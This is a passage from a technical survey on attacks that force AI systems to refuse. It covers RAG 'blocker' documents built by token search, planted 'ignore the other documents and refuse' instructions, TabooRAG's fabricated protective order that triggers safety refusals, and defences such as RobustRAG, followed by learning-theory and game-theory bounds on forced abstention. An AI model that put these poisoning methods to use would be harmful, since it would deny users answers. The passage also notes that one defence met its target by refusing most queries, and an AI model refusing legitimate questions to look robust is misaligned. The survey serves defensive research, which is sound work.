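Refusals can be much harder to recognise as an attack in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, and an LLM uses those passages to answer it. If outsiders can add reviews or web pages to the collection, an attacker can plant a document that makes the system refuse. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) call this a blocker document in *Machine Against the RAG*.

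The blocker begins with the exact question, which led the system to retrieve it more than 97% of the time. The rest is 50 tokens (words or parts of words). At each step, the attacker tries 32 replacements for one token, asks the system the question with each one, and keeps the version whose response is most similar to a chosen refusal. This took 160 steps on average, or about 5,000 queries per blocker. The attacker does not need to know which LLM the system uses or see the other documents.

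Shafran and colleagues count a question as jammed if the system answered it before they added the blocker but not afterward. Their blockers jammed between 28% and 73% of questions across six open models and two sets of questions. A plain instruction to ignore the other documents and refuse to answer jammed up to 90%, but it works only on LLMs that follow instructions planted in documents.

The overall abstention rate is a poor indicator of this attack. LLMs often decline to answer, and a refusal contains no claim that a user could check. In the experiments, the system retrieved each blocker only for the question it targeted, so a single blocker hardly changes the overall rate. A general rise in refusals is not clear evidence of an attack either. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) withdraws an earlier proposal to use abstention as a simple warning signal. Although abstention rose with the number of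 corrupted passages, passages that were irrelevant but not corrupted made the system abstain every time.

Newer models resist the original attack better. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated it on questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set based on Wikipedia. The attack succeeded on 21.5% of questions with GPT-5.2, and on 5.0% when a filter screened the documents for planted instructions. The paper's own attack, TabooRAG, contains no instructions to filter out. It plants a document that makes a harmless question look risky, such as a fabricated protective order covering the person the user is asking about. The LLM then refuses under its own safety rules. The attacker develops the document on a substitute system, without having to query the target. Across nine models, TabooRAG's success rate after filtering was 67.3% higher, in relative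 terms, than the average of the best earlier attacks.

### How RobustRAG treats "I don't know"

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system that limits the influence of any single document. In ordinary RAG, the LLM reads the blocker together with the other passages, so the blocker can spoil the whole answer. RobustRAG gives the LLM each passage separately and then combines the responses, so one blocker among ten passages can spoil only one of the ten responses.

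For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. For free text, one method extracts keywords from each response, counts each keyword at most once per response and prompts the LLM to answer using the most frequent ones. RobustRAG instructs the LLM to respond "I don't know" if a passage contains nothing relevant, and it leaves those responses out. In the short-answer tests, a keyword must appear in at least min(0.2n, 3) of the n remaining responses.

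Suppose a user asks for the highest mountain and the attacker controls one of ten passages. Of the other nine, six lead to "Everest" and three to "I don't know". If the attacker's passage also leads to "I don't know", n is 6, the threshold is 1.2, and "Everest" passes easily. If it leads to a differently worded refusal, such as a warning about harmful content, RobustRAG counts it as a seventh response. The threshold rises to 1.4, and "harmful content" does not pass because it appears only once.

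The other method builds the answer word by word, adding up across the passages the probabilities that the LLM gives each possible next word. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any word's total, so it cannot overturn a lead larger than 1. The method leaves out passages for which the LLM is at least 99% likely to say "I don't know".

Leaving out these responses makes a simple blocker harmless but gives the remaining passages more weight. If only four benign passages and the attacker's passage produce answers, the keyword threshold falls to 1 and the attacker's keywords pass. Questions that few documents answer therefore remain vulnerable.

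### A certificate that covers refusals

RobustRAG's certificate applies to one question and assumes that the attacker controls up to a given number of the retrieved passages and can choose their content and positions. In the keyword method, some words pass the threshold whatever the attacker does, and others pass only if the attacker's responses contain them. The certifier runs the LLM on every combination of keywords that the attacker could produce. The question is certified if every resulting answer contains the correct answer.

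A refusal normally does not contain the correct answer, so the certificate also rules out forced refusals. Most of the image-classifier certificates described earlier do not protect availability in this way. The certificate still has a small gap, because a response that mentions the correct answer but declines to confirm it would count as correct.

RobustRAG's certifier needs the correct answer, so it can only run offline, on test questions. In deployment, RobustRAG answers without computing a certificate, so an attacker cannot cause a refusal merely by making certification fail.

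Using Mistral-7B, the keyword method correctly answered 71% of short-answer questions from the RealtimeQA dataset without an attack, and 38% were certified against corruption of one passage in ten. For the 33% that were answered correctly but not certified, an attacker may be able to cause a wrong answer or a refusal, and the certificate does not show which. On multiple-choice questions, the figures were 81% and 71%. If the attacker controls five of the ten passages, certified accuracy falls to zero.

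### Tests of blockers against defences

Xiang and colleagues attacked RobustRAG with planted instructions and false information, and measured how often it gave the attacker's chosen answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared 13 attacks, including all three of Shafran and colleagues' jamming methods, and seven defences. They conclude that defences which change a system's prompts or retrieval procedures work well against refusal attacks but give limited protection against chosen wrong answers. They draw no separate conclusions about certified systems, so their conclusions do not show how often a blocker would make RobustRAG refuse. *TrustRAG* (2025) describes another defence and reports success against the jamming attack.

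Other recent tests leave out attacks meant to cause refusals. *DenialRAG* (2026) attacks RobustRAG and other defences, but it excludes availability attacks and counts an attack as successful only if the response contains the attacker's answer. The default tests in *PRA-RAG* (2026), which presents a newer provably robust method, use a type of poisoned text designed to cause wrong answers. A system can do well in such tests by refusing to answer. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), one layer of the defence met its robustness target by refusing most queries, which lowered accuracy on clean data by 58 to 74 points.

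Zhang and colleagues also found a simple way to keep answers available. They expanded the document collections with more texts containing the correct answers, then repeated the attacks on undefended systems. The table shows how often each attack caused a refusal before and after they added the texts.

| Jamming method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 85% → 3% | 100% → 0% |
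| Text written by another LLM | 87% → 5% | 95% → 10% |
| Trial-and-error optimisation | 59% → 1% | 69% → 0% |

Unlike an alarm, the extra documents keep the system answering during the attack. But an operator can add them only where other sources give the same answer. If an attacker wanted to suppress the only bad review of a business, or a single news report about a person, the operator would have few other documents to add.

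## Theoretical limits on how often abstention can be forced

A condition such as R(x) ≥ r + ε guarantees an answer on one input. To plan a fallback, an operator also needs to know how many legitimate inputs an attacker can get rejected in total. Lorenz and colleagues ask for worst-case bounds on that number in their work on backdoors. Learning theory has such bounds, but only for an attacker who adds inputs without changing anyone else's.

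### A stream with inserted inputs

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study a learner, meaning an algorithm that answers inputs one by one and learns as it goes. At the start, an attacker picks a probability distribution for the clean inputs and a correct labelling rule from a known class of rules. Each of the T rounds then has four steps:

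1. The attacker decides whether to insert an input.
2. If so, the attacker may choose any input at all. If not, the learner receives a fresh random draw from the clean distribution.
3. The learner answers 0 or 1, or abstains.
4. The learner sees the correct label, even if the attacker chose the input.

The attacker may insert any number of inputs, and the learner never finds out which ones they were. The error measure is

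error = wrong answers on all inputs + abstentions on clean inputs

Abstaining on an inserted input carries no penalty. The second term is the relevant one for availability, but it also counts abstentions that would have occurred without an attack.

### Thresholds on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is 0 below some unknown threshold and 1 from there up. If the learner has seen label 0 at 0.4 and label 1 at 0.6, the threshold lies between them, and 0.5 could have either label. An attacker can insert 0.5 and then keep inserting the midpoint of the remaining gap, so a learner that must always answer may be wrong on every inserted input.

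A learner that abstains inside the gap and answers outside it never makes a mistake. Consider the first n clean inputs. The last falls into the gap left by the other n − 1 only if it is the closest to the threshold on its side, and at most two of the n inputs are. Since clean inputs are independent random draws, each of the n is equally likely to have come last, so the chance of an abstention is at most 2/n. Summing these chances over T rounds gives at most about 2 log T expected abstentions, or 28 in a million inputs. The attacker can't raise this limit, because every inserted input comes with a correct label and can only narrow the gap.

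Goel and colleagues call an input attackable if some set of insertions would make the learner abstain on it. For thresholds, at most two of any n clean inputs are attackable. This limit holds whatever the attacker's goal, even if it is only to force abstentions.

Abstaining whenever two labels are possible fails for some classes of rules. If the label is 1 on one short, unknown interval and 0 elsewhere, a learner that has seen only zeros can't rule out that the next number lies in the interval, so it would abstain on every new number. It does better if it answers 0 whenever the nearest numbers it has seen on both sides are labelled 0. It may make one mistake, but that mistake shows where the interval is, leaving only its two ends uncertain.

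### Bounds for a known clean distribution

The number of mistakes a learner must risk depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters. A class shatters a set if its rules can give the set every possible combination of labels. Thresholds have d = 1, because they can give a single number either label but cannot give label 1 to the smaller of two numbers and label 0 to the larger. Intervals have d = 2.

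For a learner that knows the clean distribution, Goel and colleagues prove limits of d² log T wrong answers and 6d clean abstentions on average, however many inputs the attacker inserts. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improve on both. For any β > 0, their learner satisfies

wrong answers ≤ d log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

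expected clean abstentions ≤ 2T/β

With d = 10, a million inputs and β = T, the limits are 480 wrong answers and an average of two abstentions on clean inputs. With β = 100T, they are 640 wrong answers and an average of 0.02 abstentions. In this model, an operator could almost eliminate forced abstention on clean inputs by accepting a limit on wrong answers that is a third higher.

The proof uses a single number for the uncertainty that remains. Let V be the set of rules still in play, and let ρ_k(V) be the probability that V shatters k fresh clean draws, with ρ₀ = 1. Then

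Θ(V) = ρ₀(V) + βρ₁(V) + β²ρ₂(V) + … + β^d ρ_d(V)

For each new input, the learner splits V into the rules that label it 0 and those that label it 1, and calculates Θ for both parts. If both values exceed three quarters of Θ(V), the learner abstains. Otherwise it answers with the label whose part has the larger value. After a wrong answer, only the part with the smaller value remains, so Θ falls by at least a quarter. Since Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, the number of wrong answers cannot exceed the first bound.

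An abstention requires the Θ values of the two parts to add up to more than 1.5Θ(V). Any excess over Θ(V) can come only from sets that both parts shatter. V shatters each such set together with the new input, and this larger set has β times the weight in Θ because it has one more member. For a random clean input, the excess therefore averages at most Θ(V)/β, and by Markov's inequality it is above Θ(V)/2 with probability at most 2/β. This holds for every V, so the next clean input causes an abstention with probability at most 2/β, whatever the attacker has inserted before it.

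The learner behind this strong guarantee is hard to build. Edelman and Goel (2026) point out in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that estimating the probabilities used by Goel and colleagues in the straightforward way requires a number of samples that grows like T to a power proportional to d. Blanchard and colleagues say that their own measure typically takes time exponential in d to compute. For a neural network, d can be in the millions, and the limit on wrong answers would then exceed a million inputs.

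### Bounds for an unknown distribution

Edelman and Goel prove that a learner that doesn't know the clean distribution does much worse on some classes, even with d = 1. Their inputs are the nodes of a tree, and the correct rule gives label 1 to the nodes on one hidden path from the root to a leaf. With a million rounds, each node has 1,000 children, and the attacker divides the rounds into 1,000 blocks. In each block, the learner sees random children of one node on the path, and exactly one of the node's children continues the path. One block, chosen at random, consists of the clean draws, and the attacker inserts the others.

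Until the learner has seen the child that continues the path, answering 0 on a new child is wrong about one time in 1,000. Abstaining is penalized only in the clean block, and since all the blocks look alike, the chance of being in that block is also one in 1,000. The learner's expected error is about the same whether it answers or abstains, so its total error grows at least in proportion to √T.

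*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) extends this to a tradeoff. On one class with d = 1, for any α between 0 and 1, some attacker can force every learner to average at least T^α/32 wrong answers or T^(1−α)/2 abstentions on clean inputs. For a million inputs, a learner that averages no more than 48 wrong answers must therefore abstain on about 325 clean inputs. When the distribution is known, the bound of Blanchard and colleagues allows 48 wrong answers and only two abstentions. The tradeoff does not apply to thresholds, which also have d = 1, because the learner described above needs no knowledge of the distribution.

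Blanchard and colleagues match the tradeoff up to constant factors against an oblivious attacker, who fixes all insertions in advance. For any class with finite d, their learner makes on the order of T^α wrong answers and dT^(1−α) abstentions on clean inputs. Yu and Blanchard's earlier method guaranteed only T^(3α) wrong answers for a similar number of abstentions.

The results are weaker for an adaptive attacker, who watches the learner and reacts. For straight-line boundaries in the plane, Edelman and Goel prove that the total error is at most of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. In higher dimensions, Blanchard and colleagues give a bound for linear classifiers with p features, but it contains the factor p⁵ log⁵ T. With ten features and a million inputs, that factor is about 50 billion, so the bound is of no practical use at this size. Whether every class with finite d can be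 learned against adaptive attackers is still open.

These bounds are also weak for availability because they grow with T, which includes the inserted inputs. In the tree example, only 1,000 of the million inputs are clean, so an error of order √T could mean losing all the legitimate traffic. An attacker can bring this about by sending more inputs. The bound for a known distribution avoids the problem because it limits the chance of abstention on each clean input separately.

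### Which attacks the model leaves out

If an attacker alters a legitimate user's photograph, the result can only be represented in the model as an inserted input, on which abstaining carries no penalty. But the user gets no answer, which is the harm that perturbation attacks on certified classifiers cause. The attacker in the model must also decide whether to insert an input before seeing the clean draw, so it cannot choose particular users to block. For altered inputs, the operator still needs a guarantee for each input.

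Abstentions that the error measure doesn't count may still create a lot of work for the fallback. In the earlier app-store example, the measure would count none of the extra reviews that overwhelmed the team. Blanchard and colleagues motivate the model with a processor that predicts which way a program will branch, a case where it makes sense not to count abstentions. If the processor abstains, it waits until the condition has been evaluated, so an attacker's input runs at normal speed and nobody else has to do any work.

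The model also requires correct labels on inserted inputs, which rules out the random-label backdoor of Lorenz and colleagues. Even one false label could cause the threshold learner to make errors. If 0.9 were labeled 0 early on, the learner would confidently answer 0 at 0.7, where the right answer is 1. Goel and colleagues leave label noise to future work.

The feedback is unrealistic for many deployed systems too. Yu and Blanchard, as well as Blanchard and colleagues, also prove bounds for a version in which the learner sees the label only when it answers. A system that falls back on human reviewers is more likely to get the reverse, with reviewers labeling the inputs on which it abstains and nobody checking the ones it answers. A learner that depends on feedback about its mistakes would then get none for most of them.

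### When a classifier that always answers must fail

Despite these gaps, giving up abstention can be a mistake, even though a system that always answers can't be forced to abstain. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) describes one such setting. A neural network turns each input into a feature vector, and the attacker can move the vector any distance along a random direction. Every classifier that always answers then has at least one class in which nearly every example can be pushed to a wrong label with a probability close to one half.

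The proof uses a ball so large that all typical examples lie near its centre. At least one class fills no more than half of the ball. Moving a suitable distance in a random direction from an example of that class leads to a random point in the ball, which belongs to another class at least about half the time.

With abstention, a simple rule does far better. It returns the label of the nearest training example if it is within distance τ, and otherwise abstains. To cause a wrong answer, the attacker's input must land within τ of a training example from another class. If that example is a distance D away and the vectors have n dimensions, the chance of this is at most about (cτ/D)^(n−1) for some constant c. With cτ/D = 1/2 and 100 dimensions, this is less than one in 10²⁹.

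Balcan and colleagues count only wrong answers as robust errors. Abstention is necessary for integrity in their setting, but it lets an attacker make the classifier unavailable on every input. The attacker only has to move the input's vector far enough in any direction that no training example is within distance τ. Their limit on abstention applies only to natural data. If the classes form dense clusters and there are enough training examples, the classifier abstains on no more than a small chosen fraction of that data.

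### People who game the classifier

In *When In Doubt, Abstain*, Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) use game theory to defend abstention. A decision-maker announces a classifier and a rule for when to abstain. People then change what the classifier sees, as when job applicants embellish their CVs, but larger changes reduce their payoff more. Each person gains 1 from an accepted positive decision. The decision-maker loses up to 1 for a wrong decision and a fixed amount c for an abstention.

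Alkarmi and colleagues prove that, for a given classifier, the best abstention rule never leaves the decision-maker worse off than having no abstention. Their proof is that never abstaining is one of the available rules, so the best rule must do at least as well.

In the paper's main example, scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and people with scores above 0 are qualified. Suppose it isn't worthwhile to change a score by more than 1. Without abstention, everyone between −1 and 0 moves up to 0 and is wrongly accepted, for an average loss of 0.25. With c = 0.3, the best rule is to abstain on scores between −1 and 1. Unqualified people can no longer gain by cheating, and the loss falls to 0.075. But qualified people with scores between 0 and 1 now get a decision only if they inflate their scores.

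Abstention can increase manipulation. If people are willing to change their scores by up to 3, the best rule with abstention raises the average manipulation by unqualified people from 0.5 to 0.625, although it still reduces the decision-maker's loss.

The game assumes that no participant gains from an abstention. Suppose instead that some do, perhaps because they want to overwhelm the reviewers, and that they face the same costs as the others. In the main example, all of them can move their scores into the range where the classifier abstains, and the decision-maker loses 0.3 on each. If the classifier never abstained, they would have no reason to change their scores, and it would classify them correctly. Abstaining on scores between −1 and 1 is therefore better than never abstaining only if fewer than about 37% of participants want abstentions.

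The theorem still holds with such attackers because the decision-maker can switch abstention off, but the best rule may then be never to abstain. A fixed c also doesn't account for the possibility that each abstention does more harm as reviewers fall behind. If c rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the share of such attackers at which this abstention rule stops being beneficial drops from 37% to 20%.
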